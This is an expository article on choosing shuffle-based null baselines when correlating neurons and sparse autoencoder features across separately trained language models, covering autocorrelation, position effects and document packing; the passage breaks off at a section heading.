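# Shuffle and shift nulls for comparing language model activations

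## Matching units across networks and the need for a chance baseline

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a neural network compute. One recurring question in the field is whether two separately trained language models end up with the same parts, such as a neuron in each that is active on French text. Researchers usually test this by running both models on the same text and correlating the activity of their parts, counting a high correlation as a match. How high is high enough depends on the correlation that unrelated parts would reach by chance. A common way to find this chance level is to scramble the data to remove any real relationship, then compute the correlation again. A procedure that produces data without a stated kind of relationship is called a null. Activations on text can be scrambled in several ways, and these can give very different answers about the same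 pair of parts.

### From text to two matrices

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes many thousands of internal numbers called activations. A neuron is one fixed place in the network where such a number appears, so each neuron has one activation per token.

Neurons are awkward things to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates the list of neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ at a token by a sum:

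$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a non-negative number measuring how strongly direction $i$ is present. Training penalises large values of $f_i$, so most of them are zero on any given token. Each direction is an SAE feature, and $f_i$ is its activation. There can be many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into sets of features ranging in size from 512 to 131,072, including one feature for Arabic script.

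We use "unit" to mean either a neuron or an SAE feature because, when comparing networks, we treat each as a sequence of activation values over tokens.

Now run two networks on the same text. The first gives a matrix $X$ with one row per token and one column per unit, and the second gives a matrix $Y$ of the same kind. The number of columns may differ. The rows must line up: row $t$ in both matrices belongs to the same token at the same place in the same document. (Models that cut text into tokens differently make this hard, which is one reason most studies stay within a model family.) The Pearson correlation between a column $x$ of the first matrix and a column $y$ of the second is

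$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over tokens. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the two units tend to be above their own averages on the same tokens. The best-match score of unit $i$ is then the highest correlation it reaches with any candidate in the other network:

$$s_i = \max_j \, r(X_i, Y_j)$$

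### What a best-match search finds

The best-known search of this kind is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons, that differed only in the random seed used for training. Using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, they correlated every neuron in the first copy with every neuron in the other four, which gave nearly ten billion correlations for each pair of models. For each neuron in the first copy, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy, subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that copy's activations, and averaged the four differences. They called this average the excess correlation and counted a neuron as universal if it was above 0.5, which was true of only 1,253 neurons.

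Many of these are easy to interpret. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, some are active in medical text, and others depend only on the token's position in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for universality, and the choice makes a large difference. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the procedure on five copies of the smaller GPT-2 model with 5 million tokens. At the latest training checkpoint they examined, the share of neurons that were universal fell from 11.33 percent with a threshold of 0.4 to 5.71 percent with 0.5 and 2.41 percent with 0.6.

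SAE features tend to score higher than neurons. Bricken and colleagues compared two small transformers and found a median best-match correlation of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. These matches are not necessarily one-to-one, because a single unit in the second network can be the best match for many units in the first. *SharedSAE* (2026) computes best matches between separately trained SAEs without a one-to-one constraint, so it treats the result as an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could achieve.

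A median of 0.72 may well be high, but the number alone does not show how much of it we would expect by chance.

### Why the best of many is high

Suppose a unit is unrelated to every unit in the other network. With $n$ independent samples, each of its correlations varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best-match score is the largest of these correlations, so with many candidates it is usually well above $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of this maximum for a variable that is independent of all its candidates. When the candidates are also uncorrelated with each other, $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest absolute correlation is distributed approximately like the largest absolute value among as many standard normal draws as there are candidates.

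The same approximation works for the largest positive correlation, which is the best-match score. The largest of 98,304 standard normal draws is typically about 4.3, so an unrelated neuron's best-match score would be about 0.4 with 100 independent samples, about 0.14 with 1,000, and about 0.0004 with 100 million.

The last figure would remove the problem if 100 million tokens were 100 million independent samples, but activations on neighbouring tokens resemble each other. The effective number of independent samples can therefore be far smaller than the number of tokens, and the formula gives no way to calculate how much smaller. The formula also assumes values without very heavy tails, which is a poor fit for a feature that is zero on nearly all tokens and large on a handful.

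The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines a popular claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. It compares whole layers rather than single units, but a similar problem arises because studies report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. For linear CKA, a standard measure of similarity between layers, the correlation between a model pair's similarity score and its language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the scores were corrected using shuffled data. For a measure based on which inputs are near neighbours, the correlation stayed close to 0.85.

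### The permutation test

The correction that Gröger and colleagues used rests on a permutation test, which estimates chance from the data instead of from a formula. For a best-match score it goes like this:

1. Choose the score in advance, here $s_i$ for some unit $i$.
2. Leave $X$ as it is and put the rows of $Y$ in a random order. Whole rows move, so every unit in the second network keeps its set of values and its relation to the other units of that network. Row $t$ of $X$ and row $t$ of $Y$ now belong to different tokens.
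3. Compute the score again, including the search for the maximum. The reordered copy of the data is a replicate.
4. Do this $K$ times and count the replicates that score at least as high as the real data.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{replicates with a score at least as high as the observed one}\}}{K + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the original order of the data, which is also one of the possible orders. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why it is needed. If 30,000 genes have no effect and each is tested with 1,000 permutations, about 30 of them will get a p-value of exactly zero without the added 1, and a zero stays zero under any correction for multiple testing. By the same arithmetic, a search over the neurons of GPT-2 medium would give a p-value of zero to about 98 matches between unrelated neurons. With the added 1, the p-value cannot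 fall below $1/(K+1)$, so very small p-values require many replicates.

The test is valid if the samples are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the rows of $Y$ are exchangeable and independent of $X$, the original order is as likely as any shuffled one. The observed score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the $K+1$ observed and replicate scores, so the chance that it lands in the top 5 percent is at most 5 percent. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) states the general guarantee that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of a p-value at or below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, for every $\alpha$. The argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other particular shape, which makes the test useful for skewed data such as SAE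 activations.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that permutation tests can be viewed as tests of exchangeability itself. A small p-value is therefore evidence that reordering the rows changed something. The shuffle may have broken a relationship between the two units, but it may also have disrupted an order that already mattered within the rows, in which case even two unrelated units can produce a small p-value.

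The test's validity also depends on which shuffles are permitted. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, base their proof of validity on the shuffles forming a group, meaning that doing one shuffle after another gives a shuffle that is also in the set, and that the set contains the reverse of each of its members. Ramdas and colleagues give an example of a set that isn't a group and makes the test invalid. It uses four independent draws from the same distribution, and the score is the sum of the first two. Three arrangements are permitted: the original, and two that exchange the first two draws with the last two, in one order or the other. Both exchanges produce the same score, so the p-value is 1/3 whenever the first two draws have the larger sum, which happens half the time. A valid test would give a p-value that low at most a third of the time. A researcher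 who throws out shuffles because they don't look scrambled enough can get p-values that are too low for the same reason.

### The choice of shuffle is the choice of hypothesis

Suppose two networks read six tokens, the first three from a French document and the last three from an English one. Each network has a unit that is active on French, with activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a unit that is active on the first token of a document, with activations (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The two French units correlate perfectly across the networks, and so do the two first-token units. Six rows have few enough arrangements that we can check all of them instead of sampling shuffles at random. The p-value is the share of arrangements, counting the original, in which the correlation is still 1.

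| Rearrangement of the second network's rows | p for the French units | p for the first-token units |
|---|---|---|
| All six rows in any order | 1/20 | 1/15 |
| Rows reordered only within their document | 1 | 1/9 |
| The two documents swapped whole | 1/2 | 1 |

Every row of the table uses the same activations but tests a different hypothesis. The free reordering breaks every link between the two networks, so it tests the hypothesis that the units have nothing in common. Reordering within documents keeps each value in its own document, which fully preserves the agreement of the French units. Their p-value of 1 is correct, because there is no sign that they share anything beyond the language of the document. Swapping whole documents keeps each value at its position, so it preserves the agreement of the first-token units. The French units' p-value can't fall below 1/2 here, because two documents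 allow only two arrangements.

Shuffling columns instead of rows tests something different, and sometimes tests nothing. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose matching SAE features between models of different languages, with translated sentences as the rows. One of their baselines shuffles the sentences of one model, which breaks the correspondence in meaning. Another shuffles the order of the features before matching. But a search for the best match gives the same score for any feature order, so a feature shuffle can serve as a baseline only if the researcher skips the search and keeps the arbitrary pairing that the shuffle produces.

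A null is too lenient when its scores are too low or too narrowly spread, so that unrelated units are counted as matched too often. Statisticians call such a test anti-conservative. The free reordering is too lenient for testing whether two units respond to the same French words, because it destroys the shared language along with the shared words. Two units that are merely inactive on English text will easily score above it. Too little spread produces false matches even when the average is right, because the p-value depends on how often the replicates reach high scores.

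An over-strict null leaves part of the relationship of interest in the replicates, so their scores are too high and units that truly match fail the test. Swapping documents is over-strict for the first-token units if a shared response to position counts as a match, but not if the researcher wants to discount position as a nuisance.

Gröger and colleagues warn that their method assumes exchangeability, and that samples in groups or clusters need restricted permutations that preserve their dependence. Tokens are grouped into documents and ordered within them. So before choosing a shuffle for language model activations, one has to decide which features of the text data it must preserve to remove only the relationship of interest.

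## How activations on text depend on neighbouring tokens, position and document

A unit's activation on a token resembles its activations on neighbouring tokens. It also depends on which document the token comes from, and sometimes on the token's position in that document. Researchers have measured these dependencies in real language models.

### Where autocorrelation comes from

The autocorrelation of a unit is the correlation of its activation sequence with itself some number of tokens later. That number is the lag, $\tau$:

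$$a(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}(x_t,\, x_{t+\tau})$$

The correlation $a(\tau)$ includes all pairs of tokens that are $\tau$ apart in the same document. It is high at every lag shorter than a document for a unit that is active on French text, and close to zero at most lags for a unit that is active on the word "of".

Some autocorrelation is already in the text, because words recur and topics last for a while. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, give this part an exact form. Write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place belonging to that token. Before any rescaling, the autocorrelation of these lists is

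$$P(X_t = X_{t+\tau}) - \sum_i P(i)^2$$

Both terms can be computed from the text without running a network. The first is the probability that the same token appears again $\tau$ places later, and the second is the probability that two tokens drawn at random match.

The network also adds autocorrelation. In a transformer, the activations at each token draw on those at earlier tokens through attention, and nearby tokens share almost all of their earlier tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw this effect in isolation in a small transformer before training it, using an artificial language with 32-token sentences, so a network can produce autocorrelated activations without having learned anything. Attention in an untrained network spreads almost evenly over the context, so each layer adds an average of the activations at earlier tokens. The autocorrelation was 0.013 in the first layer and 0.066 in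 the fourth, regardless of the lag, while the input to the first layer had no such component. Training later removed this component.

Differences between documents are a third source, and they need no connection between neighbouring tokens at all. Suppose that one document in ten is French and that a unit takes the value 1 on each French token with probability one half, independently of every other token, and 0 otherwise. Within a French document its activations are coin flips. Yet its autocorrelation over the whole collection is about 0.47 at every lag, because an active token reveals that the document is French. In general, if a unit does not depend on position, its covariance at lag $\tau$ splits into two parts:

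$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t+\tau}) = \mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_t, \delta_{t+\tau})$$

Here $m$ is the unit's average activation over a document and $\delta_t$ is its deviation from that average at token $t$. The first part is the same at every lag. Shuffling tokens within each document preserves the first part and destroys the second, while shuffling tokens across the whole collection destroys both.

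### Measurements on whole layers

For a layer $\ell$ of a trained model, Cagnetta and Acevedo define the autocorrelation as

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T\right]$$

where $\phi_t$ is the whole vector of the layer's activations at token $t$, centred and scaled to an average squared length of 1, and $T$ is the last token of a text sample. They measured it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M on two text collections, the Pile and WikiText. For each curve they cut 500 samples to the same length and subtracted the average activation at each position.

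In all five models, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at a given lag, although the curves for Pythia-160M crossed in places. Autocorrelation decayed within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but levelled off in the deepest layers to a tail that spanned the whole context.

That tail comes from the averages $m$, though it looks like very long memory. When Cagnetta and Acevedo randomly reordered the tokens within each sample for Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation no longer decayed with lag, but its constant level still grew with depth. Subtracting each sample's average removed the tail. The sum of the remaining autocorrelation over all lags grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off, so a good part of the difference between middle and deep layers comes from the averages. They do not treat this contribution as an artefact, since a sample's average may well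 encode something that stays relevant throughout the text.

The artificial language suggests what produces the part of the autocorrelation that decays. Its sentences are generated from a tree in which each hidden symbol expands into two symbols, so a symbol high in the tree governs a long stretch of tokens. In the third layer of the trained network, the autocorrelation fell by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. Both drops occur where the stretch governed by a hidden symbol ends and the network stops representing that symbol.

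These curves use a fixed reference token, so they cannot show whether the dependence changes along the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the activation vector at many positions with the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier. If the activations were stationary, the similarity at a given lag would be the same at every position, but it varied noticeably.

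For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate by replacing the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions. The surrogate shows what stationary data would look like, but it is not a null for matching units because it is a table of similarities and contains no activation sequences on which to run a best-match search.

Their second measurement concerns how many directions the activations occupy. For activation vectors of length 1, let $C_t$ be the average of $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ over many sequences at position $t$. The effective number of directions is

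$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{tr}(C_t^2)}$$

which equals $k$ when the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. Lubana and colleagues found that it rises steadily with position. In a surrogate that randomly reorders the tokens of each sequence, it stays nearly constant. A token at position 400 is therefore a different kind of sample from a token at position 10, and any null that moves activations from one to the other changes more than the pairing between networks. Nulls that slide a sequence along itself are exposed to this too, because they rely on stationarity.

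Lubana and colleagues also report that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80 percent of the variance of an activation vector. They projected each vector onto the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it. This finds the combination of earlier vectors that best fits a vector already known, so the result doesn't measure how well earlier vectors predict later ones. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 arbitrary directions would capture about 22 percent of a vector pointing in a random direction. Eighty percent is far higher, but real activations favour some directions over others, so unrelated context would explain more than 22 percent.

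### From whole layers to single features

All of the results so far concern whole activation vectors, but a best-match search compares single units. The two are related in a simple way. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so if each coordinate has the same variance at both tokens, then

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(\tau)$$

where $a_k(\tau)$ is the autocorrelation of coordinate $k$ and $w_k$ is its share of the layer's variance. A layer with 100 coordinates of equal variance has an autocorrelation of 0.05 if every coordinate has 0.05. It also has 0.05 if five coordinates never change within a document and the other 95 have no autocorrelation at all. A search for matches would treat these two layers very differently, since in the second one the five constant coordinates can correlate highly by chance with anything else that is constant within documents. (SAE features have overlapping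 directions, so the formula doesn't carry over to them exactly, but the problem does.)

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the persistence of SAE features, which is the length of a feature's runs of consecutive active tokens. They used only the 1,000 most active features in each layer, because rarer features have too few runs for a stable average. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence rose from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network.

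Features that are active more often have longer runs by chance. If a feature is active on a share $f$ of tokens, independently at each one, its runs last $1/(1-f)$ tokens on average. Cagnetta and Acevedo checked this with two shuffles. Shuffling tokens within each sample reduced mean run length to between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every layer. Shuffling them across the whole collection reduced it to $1/(1-f)$, and it did not grow with depth. Runs were slightly longer after the within-sample shuffle because some documents have a feature active unusually often.

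They then compared persistence with each layer's total autocorrelation, $\sum_\tau c_\ell(\tau)$. The correlation between the two across a model's layers was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model, the text collection and whether they used the mean or median persistence. This is fairly weak evidence that persistent features cause the autocorrelation, since any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers.

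In a more direct test, Cagnetta and Acevedo ablated highly persistent features over long runs. They removed the part of the activation vector along the feature's direction at every token of the run except the last, then measured how far the average autocorrelation with the last token fell.

| What they removed | Fall in autocorrelation, over five models and two text collections |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | 3.0 to 13.3 percent |
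| That feature and two other persistent ones | 4.4 to 24.3 percent |
| All active features | 43.7 to 68.3 percent |
| One active feature that was not persistent | at most 0.7 percent |

Size explains part of the contrast between persistent and other features. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, the persistent feature, when active, accounted for a median of 1.2 percent of the activation vector's squared length, compared with 0.29 percent for the non-persistent one. The last row is still much smaller than a fourfold difference in size would suggest, as one would expect if persistence also matters.

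Runs of one or two tokens may sound too short to trouble anyone with millions of tokens of data. But a feature can switch off and come back many times in a document, and run length takes no account of that. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that does. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the component of the activation vector along the direction of feature $j$ at token $t$. Their measure is

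$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}$$

The denominator is how far the component rises above its average when the feature is active. The numerator is how much of that rise is left $\tau$ tokens later. A value of 1 means all of the rise remains, and 0 means the component is back to its average.

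Luo and colleagues computed $R_j(\tau)$ for one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B, at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. They compared ordinary documents from the Pile with a control text made by joining sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but gave consecutive sentences no shared topic. The median $R_j(\tau)$ was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens on ordinary documents, but reached roughly zero well before that on the control text. So the long-range part depends on documents being coherent, and grammar within sentences is not enough to produce it.

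$R_j(\tau)$ tracks a component of the activation vector, which can stay raised after the SAE has set the feature's own activation to zero, so it probably overstates how persistent SAE activations are. It is therefore not quite the autocorrelation that a matching study needs. A study that matches neurons would have to measure $a(\tau)$ for its own neurons.

### How fast the dependence fades

Autocorrelation that decays exponentially with the lag $\tau$, as $e^{-\tau/\tau_0}$, falls by a fixed fraction with each additional token and is negligible after a few multiples of $\tau_0$. Power-law autocorrelation, $\tau^{-\beta}$, decays much more slowly at long range because it falls by a fixed fraction only each time the lag doubles. Cagnetta and Acevedo review earlier work that links exponential decay to processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, and power laws to nested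 structure such as grammar.

Luo and colleagues fitted power laws to their curves and found an exponent $\beta$ of about 0.32 for ordinary documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the control text. With an exponent of 0.32, each doubling of the lag leaves about 80 percent of the previous value. About 14 percent of the value at lag 1 remains at lag 512, compared with about 0.4 percent for an exponent of 0.9. Tokens that are, say, 100 apart can therefore be treated as more or less independent in the control text, but not in ordinary documents.

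The exponent was fitted to the median over many features at eight lags, so it does not necessarily describe how each feature decays. Features that each decay exponentially, but at different rates, can look much like a power law when pooled.

The rates certainly vary. In the first layer of every model that Cagnetta and Acevedo examined, nearly all features were active for a single token at a time, while deeper layers had some whose runs averaged tens of tokens. Luo and colleagues took another route and trained a modified SAE in which each feature has a memory:

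$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Each feature's state $h_j$ mixes its previous value, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda_j$, with the new activation $a_j$. Training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for each feature. In Pythia-160M the median coefficient was about 0.14, and the middle 90 percent of features lay between roughly 0.03 and 0.46. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for cosmology had a coefficient of 0.918, so its state takes about eight tokens to fall by half without new input. A feature for the phrase "all of" had a coefficient of 0.000013, so its state keeps practically nothing from earlier tokens.

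Activations in larger models tended to depend on tokens further back. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia to 0.338 in the 12-billion-parameter one. A null that works well on a small model may therefore do worse on a large one, and no single decay rate will suit every unit in a search.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that slow features represent meaning, because meaning changes smoothly over a text while syntax changes abruptly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, and one for plural nouns should be active only on words like "plants". They trained an SAE to keep the activations of a chosen fifth of its features similar across adjacent tokens, and those features came to track topics.

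That result covers features trained to be smooth, so it is little evidence of how many ordinary features are smooth. Training also doesn't reliably make these features smoother than the rest, so a feature's label is a poor substitute for measuring its autocorrelation. Luo and colleagues scored this kind of SAE by the largest jump each feature makes between consecutive tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B the features meant to be smooth jumped less than the rest (0.10 against 0.15), but in Pythia-160M they jumped more (0.18 against 0.11).

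### Position in the text

Some units respond to a token's position and hardly at all to its identity. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found neurons in GPT-2 medium that depend only on position. The effect of position is most extreme at the first token. Attention in a language model covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at the first token depend on that token alone. In the five models that Cagnetta and Acevedo studied, the first token of every sample was among a few tokens whose activation vectors were ten to a hundred times longer than any others. Qwen3-8B sometimes had a second such token per sample, which in text from the Pile was usually a digit.

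A single extreme token per sequence can create a high correlation between units that have nothing else in common. Take two units in different networks whose activations are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that both have 100 added at the first token of every 512-token sequence. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{100^2\, q(1-q)}{100^2\, q(1-q) + 1} \approx 0.95, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{512}$$

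If 10 is added instead of 100, it is about 0.16. A best-match search would report the first pair as a near-perfect match, although the two units share only a response to position.

Many studies drop the first token, which removes the spike but not slower drift along the context, such as the growing number of directions that Lubana and colleagues measured. Subtracting a unit's average at each position removes drift in its mean but not changes in its variance or in its relations to other units. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract these averages before computing $c_\ell(\tau)$, so their curves exclude any response to position that is the same in every document, and the autocorrelation in raw activations can be higher.

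### Document boundaries and packing

Documents vary in length, but networks usually process text in sequences of a fixed length. One solution is to truncate long documents and pad or discard short ones. Another, called packing, joins documents end to end with a marker between them and cuts the result into sequences of the required length.

Suppose a researcher packs documents of 300, 500 and 224 tokens into two sequences of 512. The first sequence contains the whole first document and the first 212 tokens of the second. The second sequence contains the rest of the second document, followed by the third. This creates two kinds of boundary. The topic changes at token 301 of the first sequence, in the middle of the network's context. At the start of the second sequence, the topic continues but the network has no access to the earlier tokens, so the outsized activations of a first token appear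 in the middle of a document. Position in the sequence therefore differs from position in the document, and a unit may respond to either one.

Activations after a join also depend on whether attention can reach across it. Some implementations block attention between documents, while others leave the previous document visible. The control text of Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, and $R_j(\tau)$ fell to about zero, which suggests that features lose most of their persistence after such joins.

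The change at a join may be hard to see in a single unit. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on different subjects and examined the slowest 1 percent of features in their modified SAE. The average similarity between tokens' activations was 0.17 within a sentence and 0.14 between sentences. The gap was much larger, at 0.57, for the accumulated states $h_j$. This was one short sequence in one model, but a best-match search correlates the token-by-token activations, not the accumulated states. Bhalla and colleagues show something similar for a passage that runs from Newton's *Principia* through a genetics question to the Bhagavad Gita. Their smoothed features change at the joins, whereas those of a standard SAE flicker from token to token and hardly show where the joins are.

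Packing can also distort the measurement of autocorrelation. If documents of length $L$ are joined end to end in one column of activations, a share $\tau/L$ of the pairs at lag $\tau$ straddle a boundary. For 500-token documents and a lag of 50, that is one pair in ten. The two activations in such a pair have little in common, so including these pairs makes the autocorrelation look lower than it is within documents, especially at longer lags. Labelling each row with its document and skipping pairs whose labels differ avoids this problem.

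Across networks, the edges have the opposite effect. Both networks normally receive the same packed sequences, so contexts start and topics change on the same rows for both. Two units, one from each network, that respond only to these edges will correlate even if neither network encodes anything about the text between them.

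## Shuffling tokens independently

The simplest way to break the link between two networks is to randomly reorder the tokens of one of them. This token shuffle ignores the tokens' original order and the documents they came from. It takes one line of code, works with any score, and gives exact p-values when the tokens are exchangeable, but tokens in running text are not, because activations on neighbouring tokens resemble each other. The shuffle therefore underestimates the size of chance correlations in running text, by an amount we can calculate.

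### Joint and per-unit shuffles

A joint shuffle applies one random order of the token positions to every unit in the second network, so whole rows of $Y$ move together. A per-unit shuffle uses a new random order for each column of $Y$. The rest of the permutation test is the same.

| Property of the second network | Joint shuffle | Per-unit shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's set of values, and so how often it is active | kept | kept |
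| Which units are active together | kept | destroyed |
| Each unit's autocorrelation | destroyed | destroyed |
| Each unit's relation to document and position | destroyed | destroyed |
| Pairing with the first network | destroyed | destroyed |

For a single pair of units chosen in advance, the joint and per-unit shuffles are the same test. They differ when a score depends on several units, as a best-match score does. Suppose there are 10,000 independent tokens and the second network has 10,000 units that are all copies of one unit. After a joint shuffle the copies stay identical, so the best match is a single random correlation, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. After a per-unit shuffle it is the largest of 10,000 separate random correlations, which is typically about 0.04. The joint shuffle is right here, because searching 10,000 copies gives only one chance of finding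 a high score.

Real networks contain near-duplicates more often than exact copies, so the gap is smaller in practice, though usually in the same direction. If the correlations are roughly normal, dependence between candidates can only lower the average of the largest absolute correlation, so a per-unit shuffle tends to be too strict. This strictness does not reliably offset the leniency that comes from destroying autocorrelation. If 10,000 candidates behave like 100 independent ones, a per-unit shuffle raises the typical best match by about half, while destroying autocorrelation can easily cut it to a third.

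Scores that compare whole layers need the joint form. Linear CKA is one example. With the average of each column subtracted from $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator adds up squared covariances between units of different networks, and the denominator depends on covariances within each network. A joint shuffle leaves the denominator exactly as it was. A per-unit shuffle would remove most of the covariance within the second network, which changes the score for a reason that has nothing to do with the first.

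Neuroscientists also have to choose which properties a shuffle keeps. Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023), in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of mice and fitted a model that divides their activity into a sequence of discrete states. Their "swap" shuffle moved segments of simultaneous activity to other times, so neurons still fired together but lost their autocorrelation. Their circular shuffle kept each neuron's autocorrelation but removed the coordination between neurons. Both shuffles yielded almost as many states that seemed to carry information about the task as the real data did, which suggests that either property alone is enough to produce such states. In the real data, states for taste, cue and action began at different times in a trial, and this separation disappeared after shuffling.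 A per-unit token shuffle destroys both properties, so it could not have shown that either one is enough.

### Row permutation on images and captions

Gröger and colleagues used the joint shuffle to recheck the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. They used 1,024 image-text pairs from a collection based on Wikipedia. They ran the images through models from five vision families and the texts through models from three language families, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each text, they averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens to get one row per layer. For each pair of models, they computed the similarity of every pair of layers and kept the highest value, as earlier work had done.

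Raw scores of this kind favour large models. One reason is width. If two layers of $d$ units contain nothing but independent noise of equal variance, their linear CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

instead of zero. In this study $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so pure noise would score anywhere from 0.16 to 0.89. (Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their baseline will differ from these figures.) Mutual nearest neighbours, a measure of which inputs each network places close together, hardly has this problem. It takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in each network and counts the share that the two lists have in common. Unrelated networks share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, however wide they are. With the 10 neighbours that Gröger and colleagues used, that is about 1 percent.

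Depth is the other reason, and the remedy is to put each replicate through the same search over layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues drew one random order of the 1,024 inputs, applied it to every layer of one model, and again took the highest similarity over all layer pairs. The order has to be the same for all layers because neighbouring layers are similar, so their chance scores rise and fall together. From the observed and shuffled maxima they took a threshold $\tau$ at about the 95th percentile and rescaled the observed maximum $T$:

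$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In tests on simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers, the raw maximum grew with the number of layers. Correcting each layer pair's score before taking the maximum left some inflation, but correcting the maximum itself removed it.

On the real models, the correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45. It also lowered the correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of activations can be rotated onto the other, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

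You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the calibration, including the single order for all layers, but dispute this reading. CKA depends on exact distances and mutual nearest neighbours does not, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set of inputs without depending on exact distances. It finds the shortest tree joining all inputs in each network, then counts the connections the two trees share. This measure also kept its trend after calibration. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the trend at both scales.

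That null assumes exchangeable rows, which is reasonable for image-text pairs. Each row is a separate item, and averaging over tokens reduces each text to a single row, so dependence between tokens within a text does not make the rows dependent. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks, the false positive rate stayed at or below the nominal 5 percent. They varied the sample size, the width and the heaviness of the tails, but the rows were always independent, so these simulations don't show whether the rate would stay that low for consecutive tokens.

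For grouped samples, they advise restricted permutations, which either reorder rows within each group or move whole groups. If the groups are documents, reordering within them treats the tokens in a document as exchangeable, so the test can still be too lenient. Moving whole documents avoids this assumption.

A researcher could also recreate the conditions of the image-text study by keeping one token per document. The rows would then be about as independent as the documents, but this would discard most of the data. Five million tokens in 512-token documents would leave fewer than 10,000 rows, and a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about one row.

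### Why consecutive tokens break the guarantee

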